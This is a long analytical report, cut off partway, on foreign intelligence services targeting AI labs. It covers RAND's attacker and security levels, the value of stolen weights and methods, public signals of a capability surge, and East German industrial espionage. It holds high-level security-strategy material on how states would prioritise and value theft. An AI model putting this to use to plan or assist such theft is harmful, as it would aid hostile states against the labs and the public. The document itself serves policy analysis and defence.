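# Foreign espionage against an AI lab that shows signs of a capability surge

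## What can be stolen from an AI lab, and by whom?

Espionage against an AI lab is an attempt by a foreign state, or by people working for one, to secretly obtain what a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has built and learned. For years the companies treated theft mainly as a commercial danger. When RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, announced its study of the subject, its researcher Sella Nevo argued that more capable technology had made theft a public concern as well. A spy inside a lab would find what any large firm has, such as customer records, business plans and email, but also trained models and unpublished knowledge of how to make better ones.

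### Weights, methods and unreleased models

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. During training, a cluster of computers runs the function on enormous amounts of data and adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good. The final numbers are the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company's permission or knowledge.

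*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrated on the weights largely because they cost so much to produce. They are the product of computing time, data and the lab's own improvements to the training process, all of which are expensive. Published estimates put the training cost of GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, and both models are now old. Running a finished model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, but may be able to infer that from the weights.

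Algorithmic secrets are unpublished techniques and know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build. RAND's companion study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them algorithmic insights and sorts them by the stage of a model's life at which they apply. Some concern training itself, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to steer the model towards better ones, and which only a few researchers once knew. A third group makes a finished model run faster or perform better with the same weights. The definition excludes raw data, weights and anything already in the public literature.

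The weights of a leading model fill terabytes. A lab can keep every copy on a few guarded servers, and defenders may notice that much data being moved. The same training method may exist in several places, such as code on a laptop, a design document, a chat thread and its inventors' memories, so a thief can get it by hacking, by photographing a screen or by getting a researcher to talk. Some methods are bulky, such as a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code, but a method's value does not depend on its size. Experts at the workshop behind the 2026 study pointed out that the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design used in modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

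Labs also have internal models, which they use themselves but have not released. A lab may hold one back because testing is unfinished, because it costs too much to serve, or because the lab thinks it too dangerous to sell. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model called "Model 2". According to Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos*, the company used it heavily for programming, generating data and running persistent AI agents, and found it noticeably better at many internal tasks than Mythos 5, its strongest model until then. Anthropic had no plans to release it.

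Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which it opened in April 2026 only to selected partners, suggest that a withheld model can be far ahead of public ones in some skills and barely ahead in others. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) lists it at 77.8 per cent, against 53.4 for Anthropic's previous best model and 57.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 94.5 and Google's public Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.3. On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen unnamed people, described unreleased models at both Anthropic and OpenAI as far stronger than the public ones, including at AI research. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), which relays the Axios account, adds that both companies were discussing whether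 to keep their most capable models for internal use. If they do, the weights most worth stealing will belong to models that no outsider has tried. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) already counts internal models among the high-value targets for theft.

A capability surge is a period in which one lab's AI improves much faster than before, usually because AI is doing much of the research. It would show first inside the lab, because the lab can use its newest model for research before releasing it to customers. That research feeds into the next model while the public is still using an older one.

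The leading labs now routinely use AI to help with research, but a capability surge requires that help to change the pace of progress. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* described OpenAI's plan to run an automated research "intern" in 2026 on about eight times as much effective computing power as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had in total. It also raised the possibility of a loop in which AI keeps improving AI. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* declared the intern goal met that September, but Anthropic did not believe that either Mythos 5 or Model 2 could replace its researchers.

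### Five categories of attacker

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the actors drawn to model weights as "ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states". Defending against all of them equally would make little sense, so RAND's 2024 study divided attacks into five categories of operational capacity (OC) by the people, time, money and access behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the definitions unchanged in 2026.

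| Category | Typical case | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy openings | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | 10, or one person with legitimate access | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

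The figures are rough thresholds along a continuum, and they cover only what an attacker spends on the operation itself. The resources an attacker already has matter at least as much. An OC1 attacker starts with none, while an OC4 team starts with vast infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. An OC5 team also has access that a state has developed over decades and expertise years ahead of anything public. The open-market cost of a break-in is therefore misleading, because a state that has already paid for its tools can reuse them for much less.

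RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures differ. In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo illustrated how quickly small doubts about individual employees add up. Suppose 50 employees can read a lab's weights, and the chief executive is 98 per cent sure of each one. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance that at least one would steal. The calculation treats the employees as independent of one another, and the 98 per cent is an illustration, not a measurement.

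A foreign intelligence service can also gain insiders by bribing or extorting employees or by placing job candidates. RAND lists these methods alongside software flaws, wiretaps and break-ins as ways to attack a lab. Each category on the scale includes the capacities of those below it, so an OC4 or OC5 operation may well rely on one employee.

The categories describe operations rather than countries, so a state such as China or Russia can mount either an OC4 or an OC5 operation against a lab, depending on how much it wants what the lab has. RAND credits the top cyber powers with more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserves OC5 for the few operations that those states most want to succeed.

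In the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, the attackers put the most effort into the victims that interested them most. They hid a back door in a software company's updates, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. They then chose more than 200 high-value victims from these organisations to pursue further. Nevo told Rodriguez that the attackers controlled every one of those intrusions by hand.

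At RAND's maximum budgets for each level, one OC5 operation costs as much as a hundred OC4 operations, which is roughly the fewest a top cyber power runs in a year. That estimate is near at least one public figure, the 231 cyber operations that American spy agencies carried out in 2011. An OC5 operation at the maximum budget would also cost more than North Korea spends on all its cyber operations in a year, which RAND reports as an alleged $400 million to $800 million. Even a rich state cannot mount OC5 operations against many targets, because it would run short of specialists, if not money.

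Attackers with more resources are more likely to succeed. RAND estimated that an amateur has less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a lab's machine-learning software, while the most capable state has more than an 80 per cent chance. These estimates cover just this one step in an attack, against an average technology company with only commonplace protection, so they are not the odds of stealing a frontier model.

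Each score also applies to a single operation, and a state can try again. If, for illustration, each attempt independently had a 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. A lab that becomes more interesting to a state might therefore face more OC4 operations well before it faces an OC5 one.

The scale rests on expert judgment, drawn from 32 interviews for the 2024 study and a workshop with 20 participants for its successor. In 2024 the experts agreed far more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do than about OC4 and OC5. Outsiders can check the scale least at the top, where a surge would matter most. Many of the experts with national security experience said that the public never hears of the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they know about.

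The scale also uses headcounts, and AI may be changing how many people an attack needs. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview finds previously unknown software flaws and turns them into working attacks with little human direction. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, has objected that the company gave no rate of false alarms, so the claim deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, a team much smaller than 100 could do some of the work that RAND assigned to an OC4 operation in 2024. The categories would stay in the same order, but their headcounts might be too high.

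### Five levels of protection

RAND matched the attackers with five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5. Each is a level of protection that should stop the attacker category of the same number:

- SL1 likely stops amateurs.
- SL2 likely stops most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3 likely stops crime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 likely stops most standard operations by leading state agencies.
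- SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

RAND says that security at each level up to SL4 will "likely" stop the attacks it is designed for. It is more cautious about SL5, saying only that one could reasonably claim it stops most operations. The measures range from standard commercial security products at SL1 to systems cut off from outside networks at SL5.

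The scale dates from 30 May 2024, and RAND was still building on it in the summer of 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a matching set of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for algorithmic secrets. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turned the middle level into a list of 262 specific controls, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design for SL5 facilities for running trained models. A lab might protect its weights at level 4 and its algorithmic secrets at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the likelier target, but that would be a poor choice if a foreign service mainly wanted the secrets.

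The top cyber powers each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a leading lab is already a plausible target for one. Only a handful of targets get an OC5 operation, and a lab protected well enough against OC4 could still be badly exposed to OC5. The question is whether a capability surge would make a lab an OC5 target and, if so, whether its security would be adequate.

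## How would a foreign intelligence service notice a surge?

A surge can draw spies to a lab only if a foreign intelligence service notices it, or thinks it has. In 2026 the first signs were public. Anthropic published estimates of how much of its research AI was doing, and OpenAI published a measurement of a model it had not released. Neither company published the methods behind its gains, so a service would have to steal those.

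### What the labs publish about themselves

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic released a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it wanted the public, outside reviewers and governments to see more of what happens inside the labs, but foreign governments can read the index too.

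The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's AI, Claude, led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

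Anthropic derived the figures from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that labs have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The index also measures share of work, not speed. A lab can hand over a quarter of its work and gain little time if the remaining tasks are the slow ones.

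OpenAI said that September that it had an automated research intern, a claim that also rested on its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed human intervention. OpenAI is aiming for a full AI researcher by March 2028.

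OpenAI has since given rivals more useful information by publishing a graph of its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word fragment in text held back from its training. Lower scores are better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 on a logarithmic scale, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8. The company admitted that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saw a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to an internal model. He also noticed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from work done after the main training, so an analyst who watched only perplexity would have missed most of that progress.

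The most revealing publication of the year was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

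That comes close to publicly announcing a capability surge, though METR found that AI was mostly assisting researchers and not yet working alone. The report also gave a rough production schedule. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and two further unreleased models, Model 3 and Model 4, in August–September and September–October.

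### Models, data centres and money

A service can check a lab's claims about its progress by testing the released models or reading other people's test results. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Outsiders could therefore see an acceleration in public data, but it reflected a change of technique among the leading labs and did not show one lab pulling ahead.

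Released models are a worse guide to a lab's progress when the lab does not release its best ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argued that someone looking only at public models could still claim that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, but that the internal models made this claim untenable. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR reached 1.9 by including newer models that Anthropic had not released.

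Tests can also run out of hard questions. METR's best-known test measures the length of task that an AI can complete. METR set the scale by hiring programmers and timing them, according to Understanding AI. One task, speeding up a tool for testing financial trades, took them about eight hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Once a model reaches that limit, a much better successor may score about the same.

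Data centres are harder to hide than models because satellites can photograph them and they use a lot of electricity. Outside researchers already estimate how much computing power the labs have. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 analysis that concluded the leading labs did not yet use most of the world's AI computing power. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so a service that counted only chips and power lines would have missed it. Satellite images also don't show whether a building full of chips is answering customers' questions or running research agents.

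Revenue is easy to follow, but the combined revenue of several companies can look like a surge even when no company's growth has sped up. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company starts with $9 billion and triples every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

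### Staff, leaks and secret sources

A foreign intelligence service can infer some of a lab's needs from its job advertisements. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that junior technical posts make up a smaller share of the company's hiring than before, and that its managers now value judgment and autonomy more than technical expertise. They also disclose that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The change in hiring would be weak evidence on its own, because companies cut junior posts for many reasons, but it is more persuasive alongside the agent figures.

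Leaks and resignations can bring news sooner, but often without proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) reports that an unnamed contact at Anthropic told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would surpass human researchers in nine months. The contact gave no details of the model or the evidence. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Jacob Coxon publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" when he left Anthropic in September. His resignation was evidence of how worried he was, but an analyst could not tell from it how fast the lab was progressing.

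Even a well-placed and honest insider may be wrong about the pace. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Experts disagree about how much faster researchers must work to double a lab's overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its own would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it was then observing, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted as researchers working roughly 40 times faster. Redwood guessed that five times faster would be enough. A spy who learned only that researchers were working 12 times faster therefore couldn't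 tell whether the lab was well short of a doubling or well past it.

A foreign service could learn more about a surge from secret sources than from public ones. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. From the missing material, a service could learn how solid the evidence of acceleration was and perhaps what was driving it. The report is also far smaller than a set of model weights, and a service could get it through a hacked account, an intercepted message or an employee. Prosecutors and journalists have already described alleged spies inside labs.

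### Missed surges and false alarms

An analyst can miss a real surge or believe in one that isn't happening. Anthropic's August report shows how the first mistake can occur. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which a service could reasonably have treated as a reason to wait. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The two versions were numerically close, but a reader of the public one could not tell how near Anthropic was to its own threshold.

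In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its reassuring conclusion about automated research. Among other gaps, the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. An analyst who waits for an AI that needs no human researchers could overlook the same acceleration.

The November figures could also lead an analyst to raise a false alarm. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other labs' models. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison.

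Anthropic also had reasons to want to look fast. It was preparing a stock-market listing that NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* said could be the largest ever, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the whole industry to slow down. A suspicious foreign analyst would therefore discount the company's own index. METR's finding deserves more weight because METR accepts no payment from the labs for its work, although Anthropic chose what METR could see and publish.

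A state that fears falling behind would lose far more by missing a real surge than by acting on a false one. Let L be the loss from missing a real surge and C the loss from mounting an operation against a false one. If the operation would prevent L, it is worth mounting whenever the probability of a real surge is above C/(C + L). If L is 20 times C, that threshold is about 5 per cent. This ratio is only an illustration, and the threshold would be higher for an OC5 operation because the state also gives up the other target. But a service with those priorities would not wait for proof. It might first spy on the lab to find out whether the surge was real, and the lab would face that intrusion either way. This is an argument from incentives, and a cautious service that feared exposure could decide differently.

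### Could a surge stay secret?

A lab might try to hide its surge. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that a company with an AI that speeds up research has little reason to sell it to competitors. The company may also fear that an announcement would make rivals race harder, lead its own government to step in, or attract thieves.

Secrecy might get easier as AI takes over the work. A few senior researchers could direct thousands of agents, and the company could record everything the agents did and erase their memories afterwards. It could keep its income by selling weaker models. If it had built its data centres before the surge began, outsiders would see no new construction. A surge lasting a few months might also be over before outsiders agreed that it had started.

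A completely secret surge seems unlikely, though a lab could plausibly hide the size of one for some months. Developing a frontier model still involves many people, any of whom may talk, and takes enormous amounts of electricity and money. Investors pay more readily for progress they can see, and a lab may need customers to use its newest models in order to improve them. If Chinese intelligence would probably find out anyway, the lab would lose publicity by keeping the surge secret and gain little protection. Anthropic disclosed its acceleration within the year, but it wanted the public to know, and a lab with other aims might not.

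A lab's silence is evidence of a surge only if surging labs are more likely to go quiet than ordinary ones. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred secret work from missing physics papers, but AI companies have withheld methods for commercial reasons for years, so one more unpublished technique means little. A break in a regular series would mean more. Anthropic plans to keep publishing its automation measurements, and if it stopped while the share of work led by AI was climbing, analysts abroad would notice. They would still have to rule out a dispute over the method or legal advice as the reason.

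Anthropic's redactions are more informative than ordinary silence because the company explained them. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A foreign service can learn from the statement and the table that Anthropic thinks it has methods worth copying, and roughly which internal records to look for.

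## What would stolen weights or methods be worth to a rival state?

A foreign service that believes a lab's capabilities are surging can try to steal its model weights, its secret algorithmic methods, or both. Weights give the state a working model at once, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call an "immediate, deployable capability". Methods, which they call a "generative advantage", help the state build better models of its own. This takes longer but can improve every later model. The researchers did not try to quantify the effect of stealing any particular method, so an estimate has to start from wider trends in AI progress.

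### A finished model or the means to build more

A rival state that stole a closed model's weights, which the developer keeps to itself, would avoid development costs that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts at hundreds of millions of dollars. It could also train the model further on its own data, such as intelligence reports. The developer could no longer refuse the state's requests, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove the safeguards built into the weights. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that China could use stolen models to find unknown software flaws and speed up its own AI research.

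Stolen weights give a rival state only the model as it was at the time of the theft, though. The lab goes on to train newer models, and how far the copy improves depends on the rival's own engineers.

A stolen method can improve every model a rival trains afterwards, though unlike stolen weights it does not give the rival a model. For example, a rival that had learned how to do reinforcement learning from human feedback before researchers published it could have made its later language models much more useful. It would have needed chips, data and skilled engineers, and a state without them would have had to pass the method on to someone who had them.

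The RAND study cites research showing that, as methods improved from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 in one year and eight in two. A developer that was a year behind in methods and then stole them could use its existing chips to train a model that would otherwise have needed almost three times as many. A developer two years behind would otherwise have needed about eight times as many. These figures are averages, and a particular stolen file might be worth far more or nothing at all.

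A rival that stole every new method but could not add chips would still fall behind, because recent progress also depends on growth in computing power. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with better methods, this multiplies "effective compute", which counts both chips and how efficiently developers use them, by about 15 a year. Measured in doublings, methods account for about 40 per cent of that growth and computing power for the rest.

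Stolen methods also would not make up for an existing gap in hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looked at companies, many of them Chinese, that have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. If both sides use the same method, the gap stays tenfold. Some methods, such as the transformer, even widen it, because they save more computing power for developers who train larger models.

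DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the training compute, which shows what a developer can do with good methods and fewer chips. The company reported that the computing for V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, but this excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A stolen training recipe would be worth a lot to a company like DeepSeek, but very little to a state that had no such company.

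A method also loses value once competitors find it or discover something better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A product launch can shorten that time because competitors learn from it what is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs had their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A method used only on a lab's internal models could stay exclusive for longer, because competitors don't see what it makes possible. But in a surge, the lab itself might replace the method within weeks.

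### How a surge multiplies the value

A simple example shows how much more a theft could recover after a surge than before it. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a rival is 4 months behind the leading lab, and the leader then runs at five times the ordinary pace for 6 months while the rival continues as before. In each of those months the leader makes five months' worth of ordinary progress and the rival makes one, so the lead grows by four. At the end it is

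4 + (5 − 1) × 6 = 28 months.

If a theft let the rival catch up completely, it would close a 4-month gap if it happened before the surge and a 28-month gap if it happened after, so the same theft would be worth seven times as much after the surge.

The factor of seven depends heavily on the starting gap. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. If the starting gap were seven months, the lead after the surge would be 31 months, about 4.4 times the original gap. The 24 months added by the surge is a more reliable figure because it is the same in both cases. A pace of five is also well above anything outsiders have measured. At METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twice the earlier pace, a four-month lead would grow to 10 months.

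To catch up completely, a rival would normally need the weights, the methods and people who could use them. Even then, it might fall behind again. The table continues the example from the moment of the theft, when the gap is zero and the leader is still advancing at five times the ordinary pace.

| Thief's pace after the theft | Lead regained each month | Lead after 6 months | Time until the lead is 28 months again |
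|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 months | 24 months | 7 months |
| Three times ordinary | 2 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| Five times ordinary | None | None | Never |

Suppose the stolen model speeds up the thief's own research to three times the ordinary pace. After 14 months the leader would be 28 months ahead again, compared with 84 months if the rival had stolen nothing and stayed at the ordinary pace. The state would then have a strong reason to steal again. If it could take a fresh copy every three months, through a hidden foothold in the network or a cooperative employee, it would never be more than six months behind. Lasting access is therefore worth much more than a single theft while the leader is moving fast.

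Delay also takes more value from stolen weights or methods during a surge. If a state needs two months to copy the weights, move them and get them running, a leader at five times the ordinary pace makes ten months' worth of progress in the meantime. Methods lose more value than weights because, as Epoch AI points out, a company that instantly understood a rival's innovation would still have to train a new model, which might take three months. The leader in the example would make 15 months' worth of progress in that time. A state in a hurry would probably want the weights first, unless the methods could also improve models it already had.

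### Enough chips to use the model

Running one copy of a frontier model takes so few chips that almost any state could afford them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. If each weight takes up one byte, the model fills 2.8 terabytes, which 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold. A working system would need some more memory for the text it processes.

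For some kinds of espionage, a rival state might need to run only a few copies of a stolen model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tested public models on a simulated attack on a company. A full attempt cost about £65, and the best model completed more than half of the attack. A state that stole a stronger model to help its hackers would not need a national network of data centres.

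Speeding up AI research takes far more computing power, because thousands of copies of the model may have to work at once and their ideas need testing. Epoch AI found that experiments already take up most of the leading labs' spending on computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A thief with a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many copies and experiments. Each copy would be as capable as the original, but the thief's pace of three in the example may still be too high. A government could partly make up for the shortage by pooling chips from several companies, which a private competitor could not do.

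The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, according to evidence collected by Woodward and Rogoyski. Russia and every other state share the remaining tenth. For those states, a stolen model would mainly be useful for a limited number of tasks or as something to trade. Even China would have to take chips from other work to run it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

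A thief could save computing power by using the stolen model to train a smaller one. DeepSeek did this with its own R1, and the results show how much ability a model can lose as it shrinks:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | GPQA (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Smaller model trained on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
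| Smaller model trained on R1's outputs | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Smaller model trained on R1's outputs | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the numbers a model uses for each token, so they are a rough guide to the cost of running it. The 7-billion version needs about a fifth of R1's computing per token and keeps about two-thirds of its scores on these two tests. That trade-off might suit software that a state wants to use widely, but it would not suit AI research, where a state wants the strongest model it can get.

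### Cheaper ways to catch up

A state would have less reason to steal a model if it could get something nearly as good legally or at little risk. One alternative is distillation, in which a developer sends a competitor's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, without access to the competitor's weights. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude.

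Distillation can save a lot of computing power. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and it guesses that distillation can make a developer several times more efficient across a broad range of skills. The savings are larger for a single skill such as mathematics. But Epoch AI doubts that distillation can close a tenfold gap in computing power. A distilled model may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, and making it reason well in many settings will probably still require training by trial and error.

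A state could spend even less by waiting for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best of these were about four months behind the best closed models. For each day from January to late May, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The lag was six months on a stricter test, which required the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's. A state that stole the weights of a model already on sale might therefore gain less than half a year over one that waited.

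That is probably an underestimate, because open models tend to do worse on tests that their developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap also varies by skill. In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key tests. But British and American government testers found it much weaker at hacking. They gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never turned one into full control of the program, while the strongest closed models did so with about 20. In October,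 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

Even so, open Chinese models are good enough to make a lab's released models less attractive to steal. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

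Neither distillation nor open models can supply an internal model, because competitors can't query it or download it. At best, the lab might sell a smaller model trained on the internal model's outputs, and competitors could distil that diluted version. An open model could eventually match the internal one if another developer reached the same level independently. In the worked example, developers at the ordinary pace would need 28 months to get there.

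### Why internal models matter most

Delaney and Acharya based their case for protecting internal models largely on this gap. A state that steals a model's weights only after its release stays behind the lab, which is already using something better. To reach the frontier, the state has to steal the internal model while it is new.

Their second argument is that a thief who stole an internal model capable of AI research could run as many copies as its chips allowed, around the clock. The weights would then have some of the lasting value that methods normally have, since the stolen model could help design its own successors. The table above therefore allows for the thief speeding up after the theft. A stolen chatbot that could only answer customers' questions would not speed up the thief's work.

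Delaney and Acharya add that China's plentiful energy and willingness to build at scale could then shift the balance of technological power in its favour. That would take time. Epoch AI thought Chinese companies were unlikely to narrow the computing gap much within two or three years, because of American export controls and the difficulty of making enough chips at home. If the surge lasted for months, China would have to use the stolen model mostly on chips it already had, though its power stations and factories would matter more if progress continued for several years.

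The argument also depends on the internal model being much better than the public ones at the task the state cares about. Mythos Preview's scores were uneven, so a state that stole it could have gained a great deal in automating programming but perhaps little in chemistry.

### What East Germany gained from stolen technology

As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights, so nobody has been able to measure what a state gains from such a theft. But *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measures what East Germany gained by spying on the West between 1970 and 1989. Western export controls kept East Germany from buying advanced technology, much as American controls now restrict China's access to chips.

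The Stasi, East Germany's secret police and intelligence service, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants sent home, and the database survived the fall of the regime by luck. An earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes 189,725 items from 2,968 informants, each with a date, a source and a set of keywords. The economists used the keywords to match 151,627 of the items to 16 industries. About 100,000 concerned computers and electronics.

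They then calculated each industry's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If espionage worked, East German industries that received more stolen information should then have narrowed the productivity gap with their West German counterparts. The economists adjusted for how far behind each industry had started and for its own research, which they estimated from patent applications.

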